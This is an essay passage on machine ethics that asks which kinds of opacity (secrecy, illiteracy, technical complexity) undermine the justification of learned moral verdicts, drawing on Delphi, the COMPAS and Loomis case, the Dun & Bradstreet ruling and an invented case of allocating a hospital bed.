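# Which Kinds of Opacity Make a Machine's Moral Judgments Unjustifiable

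## Learned moral judgment and the complaint that it is opaque

Machine ethics is the study of whether computer systems can make moral judgments and how to build them to do so well. Its older systems used rules. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) gives the example of MedEthEx, a 2007 program that applied four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy and justice) to clinical dilemmas. A doctor who doubted one of its recommendations could trace it back to the principle behind it. Many newer systems don't allow this. They make learned moral judgments, which come from examples or feedback rather than from rules their makers wrote.

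Critics often complain that machines that learn to make moral judgments are opaque. Here, a process is opaque to a person who cannot know or understand how or why it gives its results. Many critics conclude that nobody can justify an opaque system's decisions. Whether that follows depends on the kind of opacity, because the word covers several conditions that have little in common.

### From labelled cases to verdicts

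Learned moral judgment uses the same method as spam filters. People label a collection of cases, marking messages as spam or not spam, or actions as rude or fine. A neural network, which is a very long chain of multiplications and additions, takes in the description of a case and gives a probability for each possible label. The multipliers are called weights, and training changes them.

For a case *x* that people labelled *y*, the network with its current weights *w* gives that label a probability *p*(*y* | *x*). The training program computes a penalty, *L*(*w*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as it falls toward 0. The program then calculates which way a small change in each weight would lower the penalty, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. In its simplest form the step is *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where η sets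 how far the weights move. After many thousands of such steps, the network can be given a case that no one has labelled, and it computes a verdict with the same multiplications it used in training.

If people label most lies wrong and a few excusable, training adjusts the model's weights until its judgments reproduce that pattern. Neither the people nor the training process writes down a principle such as "lying is wrong unless...".

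### Delphi

Delphi is the best-known attempt to train a machine to make judgments on moral questions in general. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington and described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The public submitted more than four million queries to the online demonstration.

Delphi's training material, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1,670,620 examples, of which 1,388,260 were used for training and the rest for checking and testing. Each pairs a short description of an everyday situation with a judgment. Most come from the Social Chemistry collection, for which crowdworkers read situations from sources such as the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and the advice column Dear Abby, and wrote rules of thumb about them, for instance that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. Three smaller collections supply clear-cut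 moral scenarios, short stories with a moral and an immoral ending, and offensive social-media posts. People made many fewer than 1.7 million judgments, because Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, which the researchers multiplied by adding context to actions, turning statements into questions and negating judgments.

The researchers built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's language model T5 with 11 billion weights that had already been trained on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank for 400,000 updates of sixteen examples each, which took about 72 hours. On cases it had not seen, Delphi scored 92.8 per cent, which the preprint describes as the share of cases in which it predicts "the correct judgment". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*)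 more carefully describes the same figure as the rate of agreement with crowdworkers, most of them educated, white and American. On the stricter task of sorting situations into good, bad and up to the individual, the preprint reports 80.4 per cent.

Delphi's errors are odd in a way that matters for the complaint about opacity. It labelled practising the drums "okay" at 12:00pm or 12:15pm but "rude" at 12:30pm. Torturing a cat "in secret" was "cruel", but torturing one "if others don't see it" was "okay". Genocide was "okay" if it "creates jobs". Visitors to the demonstration found more errors. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* records that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Jiang and colleagues admitted, in a passage quoted in Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent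 of Moral Dilemmas*, that Delphi struggles with unlawful acts; for example, being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

An engineer could fix such a mistake in a rule-based program by finding the bad rule and deleting it. The mistake about the drums can't be fixed that way, because nobody wrote a rule about 12:30 and no line in the weights states one. The model had to be corrected the way it was taught, by training on examples. Jiang and colleagues picked 78,131 queries from the demonstration, many of them about gender, race and other social identities, and had at least three people check the answer to each. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, with the corrections added. On a test of whether the model affirms human rights for 213 groups of people, the error rate fell from 1.30 to 0.68 per cent, but the new weights are no easier to read than the old ones.

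The researchers take their inspiration from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one might collect many people's moral judgments and look for patterns in them. As Jiang and colleagues describe the proposal, a careful theorist would then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called explications, and extend those principles to new situations. Delphi goes directly from the old judgments to the new situations, without stating any principles that a critic could read.

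In 2025 the Delphi team, calling Delphi an "otherwise opaque neural model", tried to make its judgments easier to trace. Their hybrid system splits a situation into parts, judges the parts using both Delphi and ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, marks where the verdicts conflict, and computes which ones to discard. When asked about mass genocide for the greater good, the hybrid gives a negative verdict, and a reader can see the rule against killing in the diagram. It did 3.7 per cent better than plain Delphi on deliberately provocative cases and 2.0 per cent worse on the Norm Bank. The hybrid is more legible than Delphi, but only partly, because some of the boxes in the diagram are Delphi's own verdicts, which a reader can trace no further than the model's 11 billion weights.

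### Pretraining and feedback

The general language models behind today's chatbots learn to make moral judgments mostly without a moral textbook. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. People praise, blame and excuse one another throughout that text, so weights that predict it well also come to reproduce much of how people judge. The model is then trained on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and trainers adjust the language model's weights to raise that predicted preference while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model grades answers against a written list of principles, and trainers use the grades to adjust the language model. The principles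 guide training, but the weights produce the answer to a user's question, and nobody can tell from the weights which principle, if any, affected it. Brophy says that language models in general do not follow rules in any robust sense, but approximate patterns of behaviour found in data.

### The complaint

Put as an argument, the complaint runs like this:

1. Nobody can trace a learned moral verdict back to a principle.
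2. If nobody can trace a verdict back to a principle, nobody can justify it.
3. So nobody can justify a learned moral verdict.

For Delphi the first premise is close to true. Its makers, Jiang and colleagues, can avoid the argument by denying that Delphi's outputs are moral verdicts in the relevant sense. They say Delphi describes what people think, much as the World Values Survey does, and a survey has to be accurate but doesn't need a moral justification. Talat and colleagues reject this in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argue that a system is no longer describing when it makes predictions about new cases, and they point out that Delphi's makers name "Judge" as the last of four stages in a machine ethics system. Jiang and colleagues reply that treating the common opinion as binding would take a further argument, which they do not offer, and that nobody should use Delphi as a moral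 authority. Both sides have a point, but the dispute matters much less once someone acts on a verdict. A person who refuses a loan or allots a hospital bed because of a system's output has made a moral decision, whatever the builders meant the output to be.

The second premise is the weak one. It confuses whether a decision can be inspected with whether it is justified, and a decision can be either one without the other. Suppose a judge weighs a case carefully and files her written reasons, and then she dies and the file burns. Nobody can now inspect how she reached her decision, but losing the file did not make the decision worse. Now suppose a hospital fills its intensive-care beds in alphabetical order of surname. Anyone could easily check the allocations, but surname order is not a moral reason to treat one patient before another.

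A critic may answer that the party who lost before the judge is still owed her reasons and can no longer get them. That is true, but it is a different fault from the decision being wrong. Calling a decision "unjustifiable" can mean that there are no good reasons for it, that it was not made because of those reasons, that the person relying on it lacks adequate grounds for thinking it right, or that nobody can give the reasons to the people it affects. The complaint about opacity shifts between these meanings.

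Brophy fully accepts the first premise, since he holds that a language model's decisions are spread over billions of weights in which nobody can locate coherent reasons. But he rejects the second. He argues that justification for such systems should become "a publicly assessable performance standard", which a system meets if it reliably acts as a decent person would and can offer reasons that people find intelligible. Learned verdicts can then be justified, but a critic can fairly say that he has changed what "justification" means.

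Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, is closer to the critics. He thinks opacity worries people because they have a practice of explaining and justifying what they do. When a bank rejects someone's credit card application and she asks why, she wants the reasons for the rejection, not just its cause. Müller concludes that people who act under opacity often cannot give such reasons. But his distinction between reasons and causes also counts against the complaint as critics usually put it. If the applicant is asking for reasons, a full printout of the bank's arithmetic would let her inspect every step without answering her question.

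### Opaque to whom

Müller also observes that writers on the "black box" seldom say to whom the box is black. He treats opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system, much as the philosopher Paul Humphreys had earlier defined a process as opaque to a particular agent at a particular time. Delphi's makers released its code, models and Norm Bank to the public. A machine-learning researcher can download them, rerun the training and see which examples went in. Someone who has never programmed would learn almost nothing from the same files, though she might learn a good deal after three years of study. Calling Delphi opaque is therefore incomplete unless we say to whom and when.

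Two lists of kinds of opacity have been influential or useful here. The older one, in Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), concerns systems that classify and rank people and things, such as credit scoring, fraud detection, search engines and spam filters. It sorts opacity by source. A company or state may keep the workings secret on purpose. Observers may lack the technical literacy to understand workings that are open to view. Or the opacity may come from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they must run to be useful, in which case neither disclosure nor training in programming removes it.

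Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge and whether they could gain it. In *shallow* opacity, the person affected by a decision does not know how the system reached it, although the institution could find out and tell her. A bank, for example, might say only that the system has decided. Müller treats this as a matter of power and notes that it can arise with any use of data, with or without AI. In *standard* opacity, the experts do not know either, because machine learning has produced patterns whose origin the programmers cannot explain. In *deep* opacity, no expert could remove the opacity, even with the best efforts. Müller's examples concern privacy. A hospital may remove the names from its records and sincerely call them anonymous, but it cannot justify that claim because it cannot know what future methods will extract from the records or what they will reveal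 when combined with another dataset.

Burrell's and Müller's lists overlap at two points. Burrell's secrecy is Müller's shallow opacity, and the opacity she traces to the nature and scale of machine learning is, on the most natural reading, what he calls standard opacity. Nothing in her list corresponds to his deep opacity, although it and her machine-learning opacity each come last and sound the most severe. Burrell is concerned with why a system classified something as it did, whereas deep opacity concerns what a body of data might still reveal. Deep opacity matters much less to the justification of a particular moral verdict than its name suggests.

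Technical illiteracy has no level of its own in Müller's scheme. Suppose a hospital gives a patient every document it has, but she cannot understand them. Her problem is not shallow opacity in Müller's sense, because nobody in power is withholding anything, and it is not standard opacity, because experts understand the documents. Müller is also slightly inconsistent about how permanent standard opacity is. At one point he says it concerns what experts *can* know, "even after research", and at another he contrasts deep opacity with a kind that an expert analyst can overcome. The difference matters because a hospital that could have found out why its system gave a verdict, but did not bother, is open to a criticism that does not apply to a hospital facing a real limit.

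Both lists also group together two problems that are distinct for moral verdicts. A calculation can be too long or too hard for anyone to follow, or nobody may be able to tell which features of the case the verdict depended on and whether those features matter morally. Burrell's category of machine learning's character and scale includes both problems, and so does Müller's standard opacity.

### Ana, Ben and one bed

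An invented case helps keep these conditions apart. A hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, Ana and Ben. It ranks them with a system trained on past decisions of the hospital's ethics committee. Each training example paired the records of patients who had competed for a bed with the committee's ranking of them. Given Ana's and Ben's records, the system ranks Ben first. The doctor on duty gives Ben the bed, and Ana's family ask why.

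They ask the hospital, not the machine. As Müller says, people at present want the humans who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The description leaves open whether Ben ought to have had the bed. Perhaps he had the better chance of surviving, and the committee would have chosen him too.

Suppose the patients, the records, the bed and the ranking stay the same, and only the obstacle to explaining the decision to Ana's family changes. The company that sold the system may refuse to disclose how it works, or it may disclose everything to a family with no training in statistics. The ranking may come from a calculation that no human could finish checking. Or the engineers may be able to follow every step and still be unable to tell whether the ranking depended on Ben's lungs or his postcode. We can add these conditions one at a time and ask whether each undermines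 the decision to give Ben the bed or only makes it harder for the family to find out about it.

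## Four things an unjustifiable decision can lack

In calling the hospital's decision unjustifiable, Ana's family could be accusing it of any of four faults, and evidence that answers one accusation may not answer another. So it helps to name what the decision would lack in each case.

- A decision has *support* if good moral reasons favour it and no stronger reasons count against it, whether or not anyone knows this.
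- It has a *basis* if it came about because of those good reasons.
- A person has *warrant* for relying on it if she has adequate grounds for thinking it right.
- It has *answerability* if someone can give the reasons for it to the people it affects, and they can contest it.

Philosophers drew these distinctions, or close relatives of them, with people in mind, and the fit with machines is sometimes awkward.

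### Reasons that favour, move and explain

Alvarez and Way's *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016, revised 2024) separates three questions about an action: whether any reason favoured it (a normative or justifying reason), what consideration the person acted on (a motivating reason), and what explains why she acted (an explanatory reason). Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason in its favour. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her tax then has support, since a reason favours it, but no basis, since she did not introduce it for that reason.

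Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so no reason favours the killing (and infidelity would hardly favour it anyway). Her supposed infidelity moves him to act, but the explanatory reason for his action is the fact that he believes she was unfaithful, which is a fact about him.

Much of what an engineer can extract from a learned system is explanatory in this sense. An example is the printout of arithmetic that would not give Müller's credit-card applicant her answer.

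Some philosophers would object to defining support without mentioning what anyone knows. Judith Thomson imagined a person who comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence causes a flash of lightning next door that badly burns her neighbour. Perspectivists think a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if she knows it or is in a position to know it, so the lightning has no bearing on whether she ought to have left the switch alone. If they are right, ignorance can remove support, and opacity looks like a greater threat to justification than the definition above allows.

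I think the danger is small. Other philosophers keep both verdicts, saying that she ought not to flip the switch relative to all the facts but may relative to what she knows. In the terms used here, flipping the switch lacked support, but she had warrant for it. More importantly, an opaque system hides how it gets from the facts to the verdict, but it need not hide the facts. A doctor can read Ben's chance of survival in his medical records however obscure the ranking is, so even a perspectivist can count it as a reason.

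### Having a good reason and using it

Epistemologists make a distinction close to the one between support and basis. Turri illustrates it in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* with two jurors who have both closely followed the trial of a Mr Mansour. Miss Knowit bases her belief that he is guilty on the evidence. Miss Not has the same evidence, but believes he is guilty because he looks suspicious. Both have *propositional* justification, meaning that a good reason for the belief is available to them. Only Miss Knowit has *doxastic* justification, because only she believes for that reason.

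The distinction does not match support and basis exactly, because a juror must have the evidence to have propositional justification, whereas a decision can have support that nobody has noticed. But the distinction also applies to warrant. A doctor may have an excellent test report on the ranking system but follow the system because she likes the look of the screen. She has adequate grounds for relying on it, but they are not why she relies on it.

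Many epistemologists have thought that a belief is justified if the believer has a good reason for it and bases it on that reason. Turri argues that this isn't enough. In his example, a juror called Miss Improper knows that the defendant, Mansour, had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints covered the weapon. She concludes from these facts that he is guilty, but only because she has read in the tea leaves that such facts make guilt very likely. Her belief rests on good evidence, but she uses that evidence badly. Turri compares her to a carpenter who can build a bad deck even with the best tools and timber.

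Actions can go wrong in a similar way. Alvarez and Way discuss a person who runs into a burning house because a child is trapped there and she expects a reward for the rescue. In one sense she acts for the right reason, since she goes in to get the child out, but she does not respond to the child's danger as a moral reason.

A good reason can also cause a decision by accident. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) describes this as the problem of causal deviance, in which a reason causes a belief in such a strange or indirect way that the belief is not based on it. Suppose a committee member reads that Ben is much more likely than Ana to survive, drops her coffee in surprise and ruins Ana's file, and the committee gives Ben the bed because his is the only file left. His better chance caused the decision, but the committee did not choose him for that reason. So the "because" in the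 definition of basis requires that the good reasons lead to the decision by being competently treated as reasons for it.

Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, challenges the idea that a justified belief must rest on an appropriate reason, and Turri himself thinks nobody needs a reason to be justified in believing that they exist. But a choice between two patients probably does need a reason to be justified.

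It is harder to say whether a machine can meet the demand. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you. She allows that a system may have reasons "by proxy", borrowed from the company or institution that uses it. The system itself can, at least in principle, have *difference makers*, which are factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. So when we say that a learned verdict has a basis, we have to mean something weaker than we mean for a juror, namely that the facts that made the difference are the facts that support the verdict. A ranking that put Ben first because of his chance of survival has a basis in that sense, but one that put him first because of his postcode does not, even if he ought to have come first.

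Identifying the difference maker may not show whether a decision is justified either. In one of Taylor's examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The bank's system may use loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it goes with being well off. The difference maker is the same in both cases, but the second is arguably less fair.

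### Grounds for relying on a verdict

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two ways of justifying the use of a model. *Epistemic* justification concerns whether its outputs are reliable. *Moral* justification concerns matters such as fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people it judges. Huang and Grote treat epistemic justification as something like a prerequisite for moral justification, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably treat people unfairly. But an institution may still have no right to use a reliable model.

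Evaluators normally show that a model is reliable by testing it. They hold back *n* labelled cases from training, run the model on them and compute its average penalty, *R* = (1/*n*) Σ *L*ᵢ, where *L*ᵢ is the penalty on case *i*. If the test set is large enough and the cases in use follow the same probability distribution, *R* is a good estimate of the model's average penalty in use. Evaluators can calculate *R* without looking inside the model, and Huang and Grote conclude that on this approach its opacity is epistemically irrelevant. They add that many models test well and then fail in use, because conditions change or because the model learned an accidental pattern in its data.

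Moral verdicts raise a further problem. Suppose the hospital's system agrees with the ethics committee on 95 of 100 held-back pairs of patients. The doctor then has grounds for thinking that the committee would have put Ben first. To think that Ben *ought* to come first, she also needs grounds for thinking that the committee usually gets such cases right. Delphi's score had the same limit. Huang and Grote describe a version of this problem in social prediction generally, where developers must use a measurable substitute for what they care about, and the two can diverge, as when health costs stand in for health needs. So the epistemic justification of a moral verdict already includes a moral claim about whoever supplied the labels.

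Huang and Grote discuss using a model for a whole population, whereas warrant concerns one person's reliance on one verdict. In one of their cases, a hospital's model that is accurate 95 per cent of the time predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is a vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, and lack of iron often leads to fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to cause too much iron, so he has good reason to think he is among the 5 per cent for whom the model is wrong. The hospital had warrant for relying on the prediction until he told it about his condition. After that it had much less, although neither the model nor its test score had changed.

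Few people can assess a test score for themselves. Huang and Grote propose that experts produce the warrant by documenting, validating and auditing the model, and that the public is entitled to assurance that the experts have done so. Ana's family could therefore have warrant second-hand, as most people do for believing that a bridge is safe.

### Giving reasons and hearing objections

Answerability has two parts, and Huang and Grote have worked out the second. They call a decision contestable when the person it concerns has information she can use as a basis for demanding that it be revoked. Under a *triggering* standard, the information must be enough to start a review. Under an *overturn* standard, it must be enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote adopt the weaker triggering standard. The information need not concern the model's internal logic. In their example, a bank's system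 refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, the simplest remedy is to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. She can then use the error to contest the refusal.

A decision can have one half of answerability without the other. Aisha can win her case without hearing why the bank treats the ratio as it does, and a tribunal can explain its reasons at length but allow no appeal. A decision is fully answerable only if the people affected get both halves.

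Taylor rejects the weaker standard that an explanation need only exist in principle. For Taylor, explanations are valuable because actual people can use them. Answerability likewise requires an explanation that actual people can give. If only a being with unlimited time could say why Ben came first, Ana's family would have nobody to ask.

### Four test cases

Four cases show how a decision can have some of these properties without the others. The doctor tosses a coin for the bed without opening either patient's file, and it picks Ben, who happens to have a much better chance of survival. Kant's shopkeeper charges inexperienced customers the fair price because honesty is good for trade. An oracle is always right about moral questions but never gives a reason. A judge weighs a case well, writes down her reasoning and seals the file.

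| Case | Support | Basis | Warrant | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shopkeeper | Yes | No | Yes, for customers who know the trade | Yes |
| Oracle | Yes | Not settled | Yes, for those who know its record | No |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the judge herself | No, while the file is sealed |

The coin case depends on the patients having unequal claims. If Ana and Ben had equal claims, tossing a coin would be a fair way to choose, and its fairness would be a good reason for the result. Here the toss was lucky, like a winning bet on a horse backed on a hunch, an example Alvarez and Way take from John Hyman. The doctor can tell Ana's family about the coin, and they can complain about it. But she has no reason to give them for preferring Ben, although anyone who reads the files later will have one.

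Kant says that a shopkeeper has a duty not to overcharge (excerpted in *Do Your Duty*, God and the Good Life, University of Notre Dame site). A shopkeeper who charges fairly only for profit does what duty requires, but without what Kant calls a good will. A parent who sends a child to the shop can still be confident about the price, because she knows that a cheat would lose customers. Her warrant for trusting the price comes from the same profit motive that leaves the price without a basis. If she questions the price, the shopkeeper can tell her why it is fair, and she can argue.

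Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a counterpart to the oracle, a phone app that answers typed moral questions, and compares it with the map app he happily relies on in New York. Suppose such an app is never wrong. It might get its answers by weighing the reasons, or by following some sign that always accompanies the right answer without being a reason for it. A user who knows its record has warrant either way, and one could argue that ignoring the app would be reckless. Someone who installed it this morning and knows nothing about it has no warrant, although both users get the same answers.

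Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star, whose proposal Alvarez and Way report, hold that a reason to act is evidence that one ought to act. On that view, a defender of the oracle can say that "the oracle chose Ben" is itself a reason to give Ben the bed, and that the doctor who cites it has answered the family. She has told them that Ben was the right choice, but not what about him or Ana made that true, and they can't dispute a consideration that nobody has named.

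The judge's file still exists, unlike the one that burned in the earlier example, so she can restore answerability whenever she likes. Meanwhile, the losing party may have second-hand warrant, for instance if an appeal court has read the file and upheld her decision.

### What follows from what

A decision that has basis also has support, since it cannot come from good reasons that do not exist. But a decision can have support without basis, as in the shopkeeper example, or without warrant, as in the coin example. It can also have warrant without support, as with Thomson's householder, who had every reason to think the switch was harmless when it was not.

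A decision can also be answerable without being supported. The hospital that fills its beds in alphabetical order can tell any family its reason and hear their objection, but the objection should succeed. Answerability matters largely because it lets people find out when support is missing.

Answerability requires that someone know the reasons for a verdict, but not that anyone have followed the process that produced it. Suppose the ethics committee goes back to the two files, finds that Ben was four times as likely as Ana to survive, confirms the decision on that ground and says so to the family. The family can dispute the figure or argue that something else should have counted, even though nobody has traced the system's calculation. But the committee has given its own reason for confirming the decision, which is now partly a human decision with its own basis. The committee would be guessing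 if it claimed that this reason was also behind the system's ranking.

### The opacity objection in general form

The complaint against Delphi asked for principles to which a verdict could be traced. A more general version covers every kind of opacity, with *J* standing for whatever the critic thinks a justified decision must have:

1. The system's verdict is opaque to some person, who cannot know how or why the system reached it.
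2. If that person cannot know how or why the system reached the verdict, the verdict lacks *J*.
3. If a verdict lacks *J*, a decision that relies on it is unjustifiable.
4. So a decision that relies on this verdict is unjustifiable.

If *J* is support, the conclusion is that the decision is wrong. But the second premise is then false, because Ben's chance of survival does not fall when someone fails to understand a computer. If *J* is basis, the conclusion is that the decision is at best accidentally right. The second premise is false again, since the sealed file shows that reasons can guide a decision even when they are hidden. The critic may conclude only that the person cannot tell, from what she knows of the process, whether the verdict has a basis.

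With warrant the argument does better. The second premise is true wherever tracing the process was the only way to get grounds for trusting the verdict, and false wherever there is a good track record or an independent check. Moral verdicts often lack both, because there may be no agreed answers to test against. Where the premise holds, the conclusion is that *this person* should not rely on the verdict, and a colleague with better information still may. (Reliabilists, who think a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer cannot follow it, will be the least worried.)

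The critic's case is strongest for answerability, but the second premise still needs support. The hospital may be able to tell Ana's family why Ben came first, even if they cannot find out on their own. The premise becomes true if nobody knows the reasons, or if those who know them refuse to share them. It then follows that the decision wrongs the people who are owed an answer, though it may still be the right decision.

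Critics make a mistake when they defend the second premise in the sense of answerability but draw the conclusion in the sense of support. A hospital that cannot explain its choice then appears to have chosen wrongly. Taylor, who avoids this mistake, agrees that opacity often makes reasons inaccessible, and infers that people should judge automated systems by the outcomes of their decisions. If a system consistently favours the rich, for example, that is enough to condemn it, even if no one knows how it works. Judging by outcomes can show whether decisions tend to have support, and it can give users warrant. It offers much less to a family asking about one bed, and Taylor says it is unclear how well it would serve all the purposes for which people wanted explanations.

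A critic of any kind of opacity has to say which of the four properties it removes, for whom, and whether anyone can restore it. For example, sealing the judge's file removes answerability for the losing party and the public, and the judge can restore it by opening the file.

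## Trade secrecy and the duty to explain

The judge's sealed file is a case of *secrecy*, which is opacity that exists because someone who could disclose how a process works chooses not to. Secrecy comes first on Burrell's list and is in principle the easiest kind to remove, since doing so requires no new knowledge. A system that gives misleading reasons for its own verdict is a different problem, because no person is holding back the true ones. We can tell how much of a decision's opacity is secrecy by supposing that the owner tells the affected person everything the owner knows. If she still can't understand the decision, the rest of the opacity has another source.

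A company that sells a learned system can keep several things to itself:

- the *weights*;
- the *training data*;
- the *intended values*, meaning the standard its makers wanted the verdicts to meet;
- the *reasons for a single decision*, so far as the company knows them.

A company can disclose one of these and hide the rest. The firm that sold the hospital its ranking system might publish every past ranking by the ethics committee but keep the weights secret, or release the weights without saying what it wanted the system to reward. Ana's family would not learn from either disclosure why Ben came first. If the firm knows why, it could tell them in a sentence without revealing the weights.

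The reasons for a decision can be secret even from the person who makes it. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The building's manager screened him with CrimSAFE, a product that checks prospective tenants against criminal records and reports whether it has found anything disqualifying, but not the date, charge or outcome. The manager turned Mikhail away, although no court had ever convicted him of anything. Landlords set CrimSAFE's criteria themselves, so the manager could know the standard. But neither the manager nor Arroyo knew what Mikhail had supposedly done, so she could not rebut the accusation.

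### What the vendor withheld in Loomis

The best-known dispute about a secret algorithm concerns COMPAS, a program that scores offenders from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, treats it as a trade secret. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that officials had already used it to assess more than a million offenders.

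The Supreme Court of Wisconsin set out the facts of the dispute in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales (offending before trial, offending in general and violent offending). The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. The sentences totaled six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

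Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighs the factors or calculates a score. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check the score, and that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The court disagreed, because he had seen the scores and the report listed 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including that police had arrested him twelve times. He could correct a wrong answer, and he could argue that other facts made the score misleading.

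This protects a defendant against mistakes like the one Aisha's bank made in recording her income. It doesn't help if the answers are right but the formula gives twelve arrests too much weight. Nobody in the courtroom, including Loomis, could have shown that. His expert witness pointed out that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also contended that the program treated being male as a risk factor in itself, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court upheld the use of gender without finding out which account was true. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem", and that her colleagues had been wrong to refuse a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss the program's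 history and accuracy.

The court did restrict the program's use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as decisive in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must include a warning to the judge that the vendor has withheld how the program weighs risk factors. The court also relied on the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

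In effect, the court defended the sentence by arguing that it was both justified by and based on the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, rather than the secret score. This defense is reasonable, but it works only because the score made no difference to the sentence. The ruling still lets a judge weigh the score in deciding, for example, how closely to supervise someone. If the score tips such a decision, the judge will be relying on a calculation that she cannot explain to the defendant.

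### Matching COMPAS with two facts

One might assume that a program worth keeping secret must be complicated. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear predictor with only two features did nearly as well as COMPAS with its 137. The features were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results:

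*score* = *b* + *w*₁ × *age* + *w*₂ × *prior convictions*

The model predicts a new offence if the score is above zero. Anyone who knows the three numbers *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ can work out a defendant's score by hand and see how one fewer conviction would have changed it.

The Wisconsin justices had similar evidence in 2016. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS.

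Dressel and Farid also reported that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately and fairly as the program. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but concluded from their extension of the experiment that algorithms can outperform people. Their conclusion qualifies the claim about human predictions, but has less bearing on the comparison between two features and 137.

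The finding shows that a secret model need not be complicated. If Northpointe had sold the two-feature formula and kept its three numbers secret, defendants would have known as little about their scores as Loomis did, even though the company could have disclosed the whole formula in one line. The finding also weakens one defence of secrecy. If a public formula predicts about as well as a secret one, a state cannot say that it has to accept the secrecy to get the accuracy. This does not prove that COMPAS itself is simple. Two models can be right equally often and still disagree about particular people, so Loomis could not have used the two-feature formula to discover how he got his score.

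### The right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet

European judges have taken a different approach. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union case, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about CK, and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. The information it did give her showed that she had very good credit, even though it had rated her a poor risk.

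The Court held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the company could not refuse on the ground that the calculation was too complex. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The explanation is meant to help people use their legal right to contest such decisions, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for a refusal.

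An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had thought CK needed much more, including the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores the formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The expert wanted her to be able to check the company's account, while the Court of Justice mainly wanted her to understand it. An intelligible explanation can be false, and CK's case shows why someone might want to check one.

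The Court's treatment of trade secrets partly fills this gap. Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret. The Court held that a country may not fix the outcome in advance like this. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. That decision should not deny the person all information.

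Loomis's sentence was not an automated decision, so only the two courts' approaches can be compared. Loomis asked for the workings of the formula and lost. Under the European approach, the workings might have stayed secret, but Northpointe would have had to show them to a judge, and Loomis would have been entitled to an explanation of how the program used the facts about him. That explanation would not have to be complete. If the phone company tells CK that she would have got the contract with a higher income, she knows what made the difference, but not why income should matter that much.

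### What a trade secret takes from Ana's family

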